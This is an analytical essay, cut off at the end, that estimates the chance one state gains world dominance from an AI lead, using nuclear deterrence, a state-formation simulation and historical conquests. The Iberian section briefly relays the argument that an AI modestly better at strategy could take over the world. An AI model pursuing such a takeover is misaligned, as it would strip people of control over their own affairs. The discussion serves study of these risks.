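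In *The fragmentation and consolidation of international systems*, the political scientist Stuart Kaufman (1997) tried to explain why systems come together or break apart. He observed that nationalism was threatening to break up states from Canada to India while technology and markets were tying the world's economies together, and that theorists had paid little attention to the combination. The 2007 book draws on that article for the ideas that empires become larger and more stable when rulers find better ways to administer them, and less stable when conquered people are strongly attached to an identity of their own. Kaufman and colleagues add that a new method of administration can transform a system quickly, because empires grow to the new limit of what they can govern.

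Nationalism has made conquered peoples harder to rule than they were in ancient times. Within a few generations, Rome got the Italians it conquered to think of themselves as Romans. In the twentieth century, Britain and France faced subjects who wanted their own states, and other governments increasingly accepted their right to independence. Kaufman and colleagues cite the political scientist Robert Jackson, who thought this acceptance was as critical to the end of the colonial empires as nationalism itself.

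Scholars still disagree about whether a conquered industrial country yields more than it costs to hold. Peter Liberman has argued that it does. The number of soldiers and police needed to hold one is easier to estimate. The US Army's 2006 counterinsurgency manual gave 20 per 1,000 inhabitants as a common minimum for controlling a hostile population. For China's 1.4 billion people, that would be 28 million, more than twenty times the number of Americans on active military duty.

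AI might reduce that number. Software could read a whole population's messages, track people through cameras and pick out likely organisers of a revolt. Armed drones could replace some of the soldiers. AI officials could also collect taxes and run ministries without the local elites most empires depended on. If a conqueror could trust the AI, it would then worry less about provincial governors rebelling.

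In Xinjiang, the closest existing example, the Chinese government still needed tens of thousands of newly hired police alongside cameras and data analysis, in a region of about 25 million people that it had governed for decades. An occupier would start without that control, and the inhabitants could cut power lines, destroy cameras and use AI themselves. If robots could do most of the policing, this comparison would be much weaker.

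The difficulty also depends on the kind of dominance a state wants. A universal empire has to govern everyone, while a hegemon could leave foreign governments in place and use inspections and threats to control their weapons and large data centres. Administrative limits and nationalism are therefore stronger reasons to doubt a world empire than a world hegemony. A state whose machines already produce most of what it wants would also gain little from ruling foreign workers, so it might prefer hegemony.

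### Rerunning history on real terrain

The geographer Jared Diamond argued that mountains, forests and an indented coastline kept Europe divided, while China had fewer such barriers. Critics replied that China is more mountainous than Europe. About a third of China's historical core lies above 1,000 metres, compared with about 6% of Europe. Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues tested Diamond's idea by simulating how states formed from 1000 BCE to 1500 CE.

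They divided the world's land into 65,641 hexagons, each with a radius of 28 kilometres, about a day's walk. Every hexagon begins as an independent state. The simulation then moves forward in steps of five years:

1. A hexagon may come into conflict with one of its neighbours. This is more likely where the land can grow more food.
2. If the two belong to different states, the states fight. The winner takes only the disputed hexagon.
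3. Hexagons on a state's border may break away. This is more likely if the terrain is difficult or the state has a long border.

State i beats state j with probability

Yᵢ / [(Yᵢ + Yⱼ)(1 + B)],

where Y is the total productivity of a state's land and B measures the obstacles to conquest, such as rugged ground and extreme heat or cold, in whichever disputed hexagon is harder to take. Suppose that one state has 60 units of productivity and the other 40. On easy ground B is zero, so the stronger state wins 60% of the time and the weaker 40%. In very rugged country B is about two. The stronger state then wins 20% of the time and the weaker 13%, and the remaining wars end without a conquest.

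The sea is also a barrier. Wars across it are rarer than wars on land and can reach only about 330 kilometres, and a state fighting one can use only a third of the resources it holds on the other side.

Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues ran the main version of their model 30 times. China unified quickly "across all simulations", while Europe "always remains fragmented". They measured unity by summing the squares of each state's share of the hexagons in a region, which gives 1 if one state holds them all. China's average passed 0.5 around the year 500 and was close to 1 by 1500. Europe's was still about 0.2 in 1500, the same as if five equal states divided the continent.

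The team removed one feature at a time to find what produced the difference. Making land equally productive everywhere hardly changed the result, so terrain alone was enough to produce the difference. Without the obstacles of terrain, climate and sea, Europe also unified, but a few centuries after China, because China's best farmland lay close together. The two regions unified at a similar pace only when the team removed both the obstacles and the differences in farmland.

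The location of mountains therefore mattered more than their number. Europe's mountains separate several centres of similar size, while China's lie mostly to the south and west of one large plain. This may explain why Kaufman and colleagues found no consistent effect of geography in their case studies, since comparing flat with rugged countries can miss an effect that depends on where the barriers are. They noted that city-states lasted both on the flat land of Mesopotamia and in mountainous Greece, and that mountains didn't prevent the Medes from uniting Iran.

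The simulation can repeat the same history many times with different luck. China unified under Qin only once, and nobody can tell from that event alone whether Qin was lucky. The model produced unification 30 times in a row, which would have been unlikely if the chance of unification in the model were below 90%. More runs would make that estimate more precise, but they wouldn't correct any error in the model's rules, because every run uses the same rules.

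Some of the model's rules are clearly too simple, since states can't form alliances or invent better weapons. The team didn't simulate alliances but expects them to strengthen its result, because Europe's several centres could join forces against a leader, while China's smaller states had little choice but to submit to the northern state. If Europe stays divided in the model even without alliances, though, its division up to 1500 can be explained without deliberate balancing or Dehio's outside rescuers. All the bids on Dehio's list came later, when states had better ships and guns.

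The no-obstacles version also eliminates rebellion, because the chance that a hexagon breaks away depends on the same measure of difficult terrain as the chance of conquering it. The result therefore can't show whether Europe unified because conquest became easier or because hexagons could no longer break away. In the main version, a state that ruled all of Europe would lose about 90 hexagons to secession every 250 years, compared with about 22 for a state that ruled China.

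The model matches history unevenly. It produces states that resemble France and a nearly unified Spain, but no Mongol Empire. Its first version put large empires in Argentina and the eastern United States, because it assumed that maize had been available throughout the Americas from the start. The team corrected this by adding the slow spread of maize and the use of guano as fertiliser in Peru. These corrections are reasonable, but needing them after the outcome was known makes the model less reliable for a system whose outcome is unknown. The model is also late on China, where Qin had conquered its rivals seven centuries before the simulated average passed 0.5.

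Rome is the most useful case for thinking about a technological lead. In simulations, neither better harvests around the Mediterranean nor a Roman military advantage alone produced anything like the Roman Empire. Together they produced larger Mediterranean empires, but these seldom reached beyond the Alps. Another test started from the map of 250 CE, when Rome still dominated Europe. If the Roman Empire collapsed, it never returned, while China reunified after every collapse. An advantage that lets a state win more battles may therefore not be enough where geography favours several centres of power. The size of the advantage presumably matters too, and AI might give a much larger one than Rome had.

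Today's great powers are laid out more like Europe's historical states than China's. North America, East Asia, Europe and India are separate centres of wealth and population, with oceans, deserts or high mountains between many of them. This resemblance would lower the estimated chance that one state comes to dominate. But if AI made distance and terrain unimportant and allowed a ruler to suppress every secession, the world would be closer to the version of the model in which Europe unified. Even then, unification in the model takes centuries, partly because the loser of a war gives up only one hexagon, and the model cannot represent a state that disarms all its rivals in a week.

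### Which differences can past cases measure?

Past systems varied in travel time, terrain, administrative methods and the number of separate centres. They also varied in openness to outsiders, from the open system of modern Europe to the isolated Hawaiian islands. With enough independent cases, a scholar could estimate how much each of these factors changes the rate of dominance.

Some of these variables now lie far outside their past range, so past systems can suggest the direction of their effects but not the size. Historians can compare a system that an army crossed in one month with one that took four, and perhaps find that the smaller one unified sooner. Extending that relationship to a world that missiles cross in half an hour assumes that it keeps the same form over a range nobody has observed. Complete closure raises a similar problem, because even Hawaii and Japan received weapons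 from elsewhere.

No ancient state system had government by AI or nuclear deterrence, so studying more ancient cases can't show what effect either has. A modeller could add AI police to the hexagon simulation by lowering the chance of secession, but would have to use evidence about the technology to decide how far to lower it.

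## How much do nuclear weapons separate the present from earlier systems?

In the ancient state systems that the base rates come from, a state that could defeat its rivals' armies could take over their land and people. Many scholars think this no longer holds against nuclear-armed states that can retaliate after a surprise attack. If they are right, ancient rates of conquest are a poor guide to relations between today's great powers, unless AI removes the ability to retaliate.

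### Why strength may no longer bring conquest

The United States spreads its nuclear weapons among underground silos, bombers and submarines so that it can retaliate after a nuclear attack, an ability known as second-strike capability. Russia and China also carry missiles on trucks, while Britain relies on submarines alone. An attacker that missed even one submarine could lose dozens of cities.

The political scientist Robert Jervis gave the best-known account of how nuclear weapons changed war. In *The Political Effects of Nuclear Weapons* (1988), he distinguishes two senses in which a state can win a war. It can end the war better off than it began, or better off than if it had made the concessions that would have prevented the war. Britain did not win the Second World War in the first sense, but it did in the second, because submitting to Hitler would have been worse. Jervis argues that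 nobody can win an all-out nuclear war in either sense. Such a war could also be over within hours, whereas earlier wars usually took years to do enormous damage, which left time to negotiate.

Before nuclear weapons, a state generally had to defeat an enemy's army before it could do much harm to the people that army protected. A nuclear-armed state can destroy its enemy's cities even while its own army is losing. James Fearon, in a chapter of Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), gives the example of North Korea, which has 7% of the population of the United States and 2% of China's. In earlier times, it would have needed a great power as an ally to survive a determined attack by another great power. Now it can deter an invasion without an ally.

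Fearon compares older conflicts to wrestling matches, which the bigger and more skilful side tends to win. He compares nuclear crises to auctions, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The weaker state can outbid the stronger one if it cares more about the outcome, as a government fighting for its survival usually does.

In the simple model of distance, an attacker succeeds if it arrives stronger than the defender. Against a state with a secure second strike, an attacker could arrive many times stronger and still lose more than it gained. *Long Live the (Nuclear) Revolution* (D'Ambruoso, 2021) describes the claim in nuclear revolution theory that a small nuclear force and a large one are then "functionally equivalent".

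Nuclear weapons haven't prevented smaller wars. Jervis points out that the Soviet Union and China fought on their border, and that Syria nearly drove Israel off the Golan Heights in 1973. Stephen Walt, in *Rethinking the "Nuclear Revolution"*, accepts the core logic of Jervis's argument but doubts that nuclear weapons changed international politics as much as Jervis expected. Forecasting AI dominance requires only the narrower claim that no state can conquer a major power that has a secure second-strike capability, and Walt doesn't dispute it.

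### Conquest since 1945

Conquest used to be a common way for states to disappear. Nearly half the states on the map in 1816 no longer exist, according to Tanisha Fazal's *State Death* (2007). Between 1935 and 1941, Germany, Italy and the Soviet Union took over more than a dozen countries.

Altman (2020) found in *The Evolution of Territorial Conquest After 1945* that attempts by one state to take all of another have been much rarer since 1945, although attempts to take part of one have remained common. By 2020 there had been only four attempts to take whole states. North Korea invaded the South in 1950 and failed. In 1975 North Vietnam conquered South Vietnam, and Indonesia annexed Timor-Leste, which it gave up in 1999. Iraq annexed Kuwait in 1990 and lost it within months. Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 was a fifth attempt, which RealClearWorld's *Conquest Is Back* (2025) calls an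 outlier because Russia tried to capture an entire country.

The count is higher if it includes states that lost their governments but kept their borders. In *The Return of Conquest?* (2022), Fazal counts the American occupations of Afghanistan and Iraq as violent state deaths, even though the United States did not want their territory. A forecaster interested in hegemony should also count Soviet control of Eastern Europe, where Soviet troops put down an uprising in Hungary in 1956 and a reform movement in Czechoslovakia in 1968. Large powers have therefore controlled weaker states fairly often since 1945, but usually without annexing them.

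None of these weaker states had nuclear weapons of its own. The nine states that have them today have held them for a combined 500 years or so, and none has been conquered in that time. That puts the one-sided 95% upper bound on the risk of conquest at about 0.6% per state per year, or 11% over 20 years. But most of those years come from countries such as the United States and Russia, which would have been very hard to conquer anyway. Israel, Pakistan and North Korea, which have more reason to fear conquest, account for only about 107 of the years. For those three alone, the upper bound is 2.8% per year, or 43% over 20 years. The record is consistent with Jervis's theory, but it is too short to establish the theory without the reasoning behind it.

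Nuclear weapons did not protect the Soviet Union from internal collapse. It broke up in 1991 with the world's largest nuclear arsenal.

### Are nuclear weapons the cause?

Several other possible causes of the decline in conquest emerged at about the same time as nuclear weapons appeared. Waltz credited the bipolar system of the Cold War, although he later gave more weight to nuclear weapons. Fazal credits a norm against conquest that the United States promoted and enforced. The political scientist John Mueller argued that nuclear weapons were "essentially irrelevant", because the world wars had already shown how terrible a modern war would be. He accepted that nuclear weapons might make war more frightening, but thought that the fear of another major conventional war was enough to deter almost everyone.

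In his 1988 reply to Mueller, Jervis argued that at least one side can hope to gain from a war fought with conventional weapons, since the Second World War destroyed the governments that started it but not the Allies. Some conventional wars are also quick, as Germany showed in 1940 and Israel in 1967. Jervis thought that without nuclear weapons, both superpowers would have kept looking for a way to win quickly. But he agreed that modern economies had made conquest less profitable and peace more attractive.

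Conquest also declined among states with neither nuclear weapons nor a nuclear-armed ally, so nuclear weapons can't explain the whole decline. Many African countries, for example, have had weak armies since independence, yet their neighbours have seldom tried to annex them. The norm against violating recognised borders fits these cases better, though not perfectly. According to the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO), Lemke's data on territories since 1810 suggest that the norm has helped unrecognised territories, such as Somaliland, more than sovereign states, although it is supposed to protect recognised borders.

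The forecast depends on whether great powers are protected mainly by nuclear weapons or by the norm against conquest. If nuclear weapons matter most, great powers should stay safe as long as they can retaliate after a nuclear attack. If the norm matters most, their safety could end with a change of policy in Washington. Fazal warns that conquest may become common again if American power or preferences change. A state with a large AI lead might be able to end the norm without defeating anyone's nuclear forces, but it would still have to defeat a rival's nuclear forces to conquer that rival.

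Nuclear weapons can also help a conqueror by deterring other states from defending its victims. Fear of nuclear war is a major reason why no NATO army has fought Russia in Ukraine. In the European wars on Dehio's list, outside powers could send armies to rescue the victims. Nuclear weapons may therefore have weakened balancing on behalf of other states, while making the states that own them much safer.

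Nuclear weapons have existed for about eighty years, all within a single state system and alongside the norm and the memory of two world wars. We can't separate their effects with more data from the same system unless one disappears while the others remain.

### The American monopoly of 1945 to 1949

From July 1945 until the first Soviet test in August 1949, only the United States had nuclear weapons. This is the closest any state has come to being the sole holder of a decisive weapon.

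The atomic bomb may not have been decisive in the late 1940s. According to declassified figures, the United States had two bombs at the end of 1945, nine in mid-1946, thirteen in mid-1947 and fifty in mid-1948. In 1949 a committee of American officers under Lieutenant General Hubert Harmon studied a plan to drop 133 bombs on 70 Soviet cities. They estimated that this would kill up to 2.7 million people and cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30% to 40%. But they didn't expect it to make the Soviet Union surrender or stop the Soviet army from advancing quickly into Western Europe.

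The United States sent most of its soldiers home after the war and did not attack. In 1946 it proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would have controlled all dangerous nuclear activity. The Soviet Union rejected the plan. One explanation is that Soviet leaders saw it as an attempt to lock in American superiority, according to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works that apply nuclear history to AI. The United States also didn't use its nuclear monopoly to push Soviet forces out of Eastern Europe. When Stalin blockaded West Berlin in 1948, the United States supplied the city by air instead of fighting its way through.

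In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Nikita Lalwani and Sam Winter-Levy, two scholars of technology and security, took this as evidence of restraint. They said American leaders did not think the public would tolerate a surprise nuclear attack and did not want to start another war. If that explanation is right, a state leading in AI might also hold back, even if it could disarm its rivals.

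The Harmon committee's estimates support a different explanation, that the United States held back because it couldn't win without unacceptable losses. In that case, we can learn very little from the monopoly about what a state would do with a decisive lead. American leaders may also have felt no urgency. In July 1949, weeks before the Soviet test, the CIA still thought the most probable date for a Soviet bomb was mid-1953. A government that expected to lose an AI lead within months would be under more pressure to use it.

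The character of whoever held the bombs may have mattered most. Jervis agreed with Mueller that Hitler was exceptionally willing to risk an enormously destructive war for world domination. Nazi Germany might have used the same few bombs very differently.

American restraint is unsurprising under any of these explanations, so it is weak evidence for any one of them. Suppose, with invented figures, that restraint was 90% likely if the bomb was too weak to be decisive, and 70% likely if it was decisive but American leaders had scruples. Their restraint would then multiply the odds of the first explanation over the second by 0.9/0.7, or about 1.3. The war plans and records of what leaders said at the time are better evidence than the outcome.

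The monopoly was also short, partly because Soviet spies had penetrated the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the bomb. Hatz reports Toby Ord's conclusion that, even with the Manhattan Project's level of security, key ideas about AI would leak and rival teams would stay close behind.

### Could AI take away the second strike?

The ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack has been less secure in some periods than in others. From the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Navy was fairly good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisier than American ones and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open Atlantic. In 2017 Keir Lieber and Daryl Press found that missiles had become far more precise since the Cold War. A precise missile can destroy a silo with a smaller warhead, which produces less fallout. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale,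 2026) estimates that such an attack might kill tens of thousands of people instead of millions, which would remove one reason leaders have had not to try it.

Lalwani and Winter-Levy describe three ways a state could defeat a rival's second strike, and AI could help with each. The state could destroy all the rival's nuclear weapons at once, which strategists call a splendid first strike. It could also disable the command systems that carry the order to retaliate, or shoot down the missiles that survived.

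AI could help a state find a rival's nuclear weapons by combining faint signals from many kinds of sensors to locate submarines, and by searching satellite images for mobile launchers faster than human analysts can. But the oceans are vast, and modern submarines are so quiet that they have sometimes collided with one another underwater. Defenders can also use decoys, jam sensors and hide launchers under netting or in tunnels. Many of these countermeasures are cheap and don't require AI as good as the attacker's.

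AI could improve missile defence by predicting a missile's path and helping to tell real warheads from decoys. But a missile fired from Russia or China would reach the United States in about half an hour, and attackers can add decoys more cheaply than defenders can add interceptors. According to Winter-Levy, the United States has considered spending about $3.5 trillion over 20 years on defences that might stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's. Even a perfect missile defence wouldn't stop a bomb that arrived by sea or in a smuggler's truck.

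Winter-Levy considers cyberattacks on nuclear command the most plausible way to prevent retaliation, but also the hardest to assess. Nuclear states use several independent networks, and some of their bunkers lie 700 metres underground. Even cutting off a government may not prevent retaliation. British submarines, for example, carry sealed letters that may instruct their commanders to retaliate if the country has been destroyed.

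An attacker has to succeed at nearly everything on the first attempt. Suppose a state has 300 nuclear weapons and its attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each one. If those chances are independent, the probability that at least one weapon survives is

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%.

To have a 90% chance of destroying them all, the attacker could miss only about one weapon in 2,800 on average. But if missile defence stopped 90% of the surviving missiles, each weapon's chance of getting through would fall from 1% to 0.1%, and the chance that none got through would rise from 5% to 74%. The attacker would still have about a one-in-four chance of suffering at least one nuclear explosion.

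The chances of destroying each weapon probably wouldn't be independent. A method that finds one submarine may well find them all, but it may also fail repeatedly against the same kind of decoy. If the outcomes were perfectly correlated, a 99% chance of destroying each weapon would mean a 99% chance of destroying them all and a 1% chance of facing the whole arsenal. But nobody could test the method in advance against all the real targets at once, so a leader would find it hard to tell a 99% chance from an 80% one. Fearon particularly emphasizes this problem. An AI could run simulations, but they would depend on assumptions about an enemy that is trying to deceive it.

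Proponents of damage limitation, a view that has long influenced American policy, don't think an attacker needs near certainty, because losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. On this view, a state that could destroy most of a rival's weapons might make more credible threats, even if it never attacked. Better AI can't settle how much damage a government would accept, because that is a political question.

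Pimpale's main argument is that AI could make missile defence affordable. In his example, an attacking missile costs $1 million and the interceptor needed to stop it costs $10 million, so the attacker can always build more missiles than the defence can afford to stop. AI could reverse this by doing most of the engineering, and Pimpale thinks it could cut the cost of military hardware about tenfold by the mid-2030s. The leading state could then afford fleets of satellites, underwater drones and interceptors.

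A tenfold cut, though, would only bring the interceptor's cost down to $1 million, the same as the missile's. In Pimpale's illustration, it falls a hundredfold, to $100,000. Equal costs might still be enough for a leader with a much bigger economy. But even a tenfold cut would be hard to achieve by automating office work alone. Research and administration make up roughly half to 70% of spending at the two rocket companies whose accounts Pimpale uses. If AI did all of that work for free, total costs would fall by a factor of two or three. The rest would have to come from cheaper production and parts, which Pimpale also expects. The argument also depends on the lagging state's costs not falling, but a rival whose AI was a few months behind could make many of the same savings a few months later.

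The speed of AI progress may therefore matter more than how good AI eventually becomes. Lalwani and Winter-Levy compare how quickly AI produces a military advantage with how quickly other states adapt. If the advantage comes faster, a rival's weapons may be vulnerable for a time. A rival would notice thousands of new satellites or ocean sensors and have time to respond, but it might not notice that a state had become much better at analysing data it already had. Even then, someone would have to persuade a president to risk the country's cities on an untested system.

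Fearon concludes that AI won't undo the effects of nuclear weapons unless it can do something close to mind control. That seems too confident about superintelligence, whose abilities are hard to predict. Rendall and colleagues cite the suggestion that people guessing whether it could disarm a nuclear state may be like gorillas guessing how humans might defeat them. Still, the difficulties Fearon describes come partly from physics and partly from what an attacker can't know, and greater intelligence would not remove all of them.

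### Would rivals act first?

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect states to act before their nuclear weapons become vulnerable. They think a state will sabotage any rival AI project that seems close to giving its owner control over everyone else, first with cyberattacks and, if necessary, with strikes on data centres. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. If the threat deterred such projects, it would be a new form of balancing and would reduce the chance of dominance by any route.

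*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, by a RAND researcher, objects that the threat isn't credible. Neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons, and there is no obvious point at which to attack. The history that Hendrycks and colleagues cite also gives some reason to doubt the threat. The philosopher Bertrand Russell proposed preventive strikes on the Soviet Union, and the United States considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, but neither attack took place.

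A state might risk nuclear war to stop a rival's AI if it could see that the AI was rapidly improving itself. Rendall and colleagues note that the United States accepted such a risk over Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962. But they also think leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction and so not try to stop it in time.

### A conditional estimate

A forecaster can combine these possibilities by estimating separately how dominance might come about with and without a secure second strike. Over 20 years, the chance of AI dominance is

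P = f × a + (1 − f) × b + c,

where

- f is the chance that AI lets one state disarm its nuclear-armed rivals
- a is the chance that this state then dominates them
- b is the chance that a state gains dominance through AI-enabled force or threats even though its rivals keep their second strikes
- c is the additional chance of AI dominance by routes that need no war, such as economic dependence or political subversion.

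All the figures that follow are illustrative except the values of a that come from past systems. The nearest historical figure for a is 24%, from the Far Eastern intervals that began with one state far ahead. If f is 10%, b is 1% and c is 2%, the total is 2.4% + 0.9% + 2%, or 5.3%.

The table shows how the result changes with f and a, with b and c held fixed. The first column uses the rate for all Far Eastern intervals that began without a dominant state, and the last column is for a reader who thinks disarmed rivals would almost have to obey.

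| Chance that AI lets one state disarm its rivals (f) | a = 10% | a = 24% | a = 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.1% | 3.2% | 3.8% |
| 10% | 3.9% | 5.3% | 10.9% |
| 50% | 7.5% | 14.5% | 42.5% |

Raising a from 10% to 80% adds less than one percentage point to the total if f is 1%, but 35 points if f is 50%. The ancient base rate therefore matters mainly to people who think AI has a substantial chance of defeating the second strike.

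Even for them, 24% is a rough guide to *a*. It could be too low, because few ancient leading states could disarm all their rivals at once. It could also be too high, because the American nuclear monopoly suggests that a leading state might hold back. In addition, a state that gained the ability in the fifteenth year would have only five years left to use it.

The ancient record has less bearing on b and c. Some ancient states gained hegemony without much fighting, as Egypt did under Amenhotep III, but the states that submitted had no second strike to deter an invasion. A better guide to c is how nuclear-armed states have responded to pressure since 1945. Winter-Levy points out that the United States and South Korea together have about a thousand times North Korea's economic output, yet have had little success forcing it to give up anything it cares about. The main reason not to set c at zero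 is that AI might offer stronger kinds of pressure than sanctions and propaganda, or help bring down a rival government from within.

The formula applies to dominance over all the other major powers. For countries with neither nuclear weapons nor a reliable nuclear-armed ally, the rates of hegemony in earlier systems are more relevant. Hendrycks and colleagues use the term "subnuclear dominance" for an advantage that lets a state subdue adversaries without upsetting nuclear deterrence. A state with that advantage might control the foreign policy of much of the world but still be unable to control China, Russia or the United States.

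## Which past conditions most resemble a state with a large AI lead?

The Far Eastern rate of 24% averages over leading states of every kind, few of which owed their position to new technology. A forecaster could instead look for past leads that worked the way an AI lead might work, and give those cases more weight. That means deciding which resemblances matter. Five features affect whether a lead turns into dominance:

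- How large is the lead? A larger one makes victory likelier, but years of technology are a poor measure of it. Weapons 20 years ahead of a rival's may double an army's strength or barely change it.
- How fast can rivals copy it? If the leader needs five years to turn its technology into weapons and rivals catch up in three, the lead is of little military use.
- Does it compound? A lead compounds if being ahead helps the leader get further ahead. In Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*, the researcher Tom Davidson estimates that only "double digits" of people drive the biggest AI advances today. A company that could run thousands or millions of AI researchers of that standard might improve its AI much faster, and each new model would speed up work on the next.
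- Can rivals unite? If they can, the leader has to be stronger than all of them together.
- Does the leader seek control? A state that could conquer its rivals but prefers to trade with them won't build an empire.

The table compares five cases on these features. The Iberian conquests take up two rows because Spain and Portugal got very different results. The last row describes the AI lead that Aschenbrenner expects.

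| Case | Size of lead | Time rivals needed to copy it | Compounding | Did rivals unite? | Did the leader seek control? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qin, 356–221 BCE | Small at first | Generations | Through conquest | Seldom | Yes | Universal empire |
| Spain in Mexico and Peru, from 1519 | Large in weapons, tiny in numbers | Longer than the main campaigns | Through local allies | No, many joined Spain | Yes | Universal empire |
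| Portugal in the Indian Ocean, from 1498 | Large at sea, little on land | Decades | Weak | Sometimes | Over ports and trade | Control of some ports and sea routes |
| Industrial Britain, 19th century | Large in industry and at sea | Decades | Slow | No | Outside Europe | Vast empire, no control of Europe |
| Gulf War, 1991 | Very large | Far longer than the war | None | No, Iraq fought alone | Only to free Kuwait | Victory without occupation |
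| United States after 1991 | Large | Decades | Weak | No | In part | Unipolar, no control of Russia or China |
| AI lead, as Aschenbrenner expects it | Very large | Months to years, less with theft | Fast | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

### Qin's slow advantage

Qin had no great invention that its rivals lacked. Hui traces its reforms, which began in 356 BCE, to earlier ones in other states, especially Wei. Qin carried them further. It removed the nobility from government and set up a chain of offices from the court down to individual households. It gave land to every registered man and taxed almost everything he produced beyond subsistence. It rewarded soldiers who won battles with land, honours and servants, and punished deserters with torture or death.

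In the three centuries before the reforms, Qin started 11 of the 161 wars that involved great powers. Between 356 and 221 BCE, it started 51 of 95 and won 47 of the 51. The other states responded with an alliance only eight times, and Qin defeated or broke up five of those alliances.

Hui's explanation is that the other states had more immediate quarrels. They fought one another in 27 of the 95 wars, and for decades Qi looked more dangerous than Qin. Qin became the obvious threat only after an alliance crushed Qi in 284 BCE, and by then most of the others were too weak to resist it. Qin also lied and paid bribes. It once promised the king of Chu 600 li of territory (a li is about half a kilometre) if he abandoned an alliance with Qi, but handed over only six.

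The other states had all adopted some of the same reforms. But by 284 BCE only Zhao was still strong enough to take them further, and Qin made recovery harder by killing large numbers of defeated soldiers.

Qin's case supports a forecast of universal empire, because its small lead grew as each conquest supplied land and taxes for the next. But this took 135 years, and the slow pace probably helped. Qin could plausibly say that it only wanted its old place among the great powers, and its neighbours never had an obvious moment to act. Revolutionary France introduced many similar reforms within a few years and alarmed all of Europe. France also relied on allies who could change sides, and they supplied half of the 600,000 troops that Napoleon sent into Russia in 1812. Qin raised 600,000 men from its own population to invade Chu, if the chronicles are accurate.

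A sudden AI lead would probably frighten other states as France did, but a leading state with robot soldiers might need allies as little as Qin did.

### The Iberian conquests

Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who later co-wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, has argued from the Iberian conquests that a conqueror may need surprisingly little power. He was responding to the view that an AI could take over the world only if it was stronger than everyone else combined. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, and the Aztec capital fell two years later. Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca emperor in 1532 with fewer than 200 men. Afonso de Albuquerque usually had about a thousand Europeans with him when he seized Goa, Malacca and Hormuz for Portugal between 1510 and 1515.

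Steel, horses and guns helped, but Kokotajlo doubts that they were enough. If Cortés had given his equipment to 500 local warriors, trained them and sailed home, they probably wouldn't have conquered Mexico. The Spaniards had also learned from earlier conquests, such as that of the Canary Islands, how to find allies and when they could get away with breaking a promise. The Aztecs and Incas had never dealt with such visitors. If Kokotajlo is right, an AI that was somewhat better at strategy than its opponents could win without miraculous weapons.

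Critics replied that disease mattered more than weapons or cunning. Smallpox reached the Aztec capital in 1520, after the Aztecs had driven Cortés out and before he came back to besiege it, and it killed their new ruler. In Peru, an epidemic had probably killed the emperor Huayna Capac a few years before Pizarro arrived, and his death led to a civil war between two of his sons. Kokotajlo answered that even a 90% loss of population would have left the Spaniards heavily outnumbered, and that disease didn't help the Portuguese in Asia. His arithmetic is right, but he leaves out the effect on government. Most of the fall in population came over the following century, but the first epidemics killed rulers and commanders shortly before or during the Spanish invasions.

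Local allies made up the great majority of Cortés's army. Many came from Tlaxcala, which had fought the Aztecs for generations, so the Aztec Empire, a dominant state, fell partly because a coalition formed against it. Spain then took control of its allies as well.

Portugal achieved much less in Asia. Sharman argues in *Empires of the Weak* that Europeans had no general military superiority between the late fifteenth and late eighteenth centuries. They gained control at sea largely because the local land powers took little interest in it. His article *Myths of military revolution* adds that the expeditions lacked the features that had supposedly transformed war in Europe, and that Europeans expanded by finding local allies and deferring to strong states. According to a summary in Resenha Crítica's *The First World Empire*, a chapter by the historian Roger Lee de Jesus similarly concludes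 that whatever advantage the Portuguese had in western India didn't let them take and hold large territories. Albuquerque also failed to capture Aden in 1513, so Portugal never closed the Red Sea to its competitors.

The conquistadors had several serious failures, although Kokotajlo thought they had few compared with their successes. Pánfilo de Narváez led about 300 men inland from the Florida coast in 1528, and only four survived. The Mapuche of southern Chile held off Spain for more than two centuries.

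Portugal's conquests look like a better match than Spain's for a state with a large AI lead, because today's great powers watch one another's AI closely and would have some idea of what they faced. Japan's leaders, for example, coped with a large technological gap in the 1850s partly because they knew what had happened to China. The Portuguese case supports a forecast that the leading state would control trade routes but not the major powers, while the Spanish case supports a forecast of universal empire. But nobody has ever faced a strategist much better than any human, so if AI becomes one, its opponents might be as unprepared as the Incas were.

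### Industrial Britain

Britain was the first country to industrialise. The economic historian Paul Bairoch estimated that Britain made about a fifth of the world's manufactured goods in 1860, roughly as much as France, Russia and the German states combined. China, where people still worked mainly by hand, made about as much as Britain but lost two wars to it between 1839 and 1860. At its largest, after the First World War, the British Empire covered about a quarter of the world's land.

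Britain never had comparable power over Europe. In the Crimean War of the 1850s it fought beside France, which supplied the larger army. In 1864 it stood by while Prussia and Austria took two duchies from Denmark, although it favoured the Danes. British governments mostly wanted a balance of power on the continent and kept only a small army, so their failure to dominate Europe was partly a choice.

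Other European states also copied British machines. Britain banned skilled workers from emigrating until 1824 and restricted exports of machinery until 1843, but workers left anyway and took their knowledge with them. By the mid-1890s Germany was making more steel than Britain. Davidson has used Britain's growth as a precedent for one country outgrowing the rest, but Britain's main rivals were soon industrialising too.

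The British case therefore suggests that a state with a large AI lead would gain empire or hegemony over states that can't copy it in time, but no control over those that can. The White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) asks whether AI could repeat the Industrial Revolution's "Great Divergence", when industrial economies pulled away from the others. Several countries pulled away together then, so a close repeat would produce a group of leading AI powers, with no single state in control of the rest.

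### First to invent or first to adopt?

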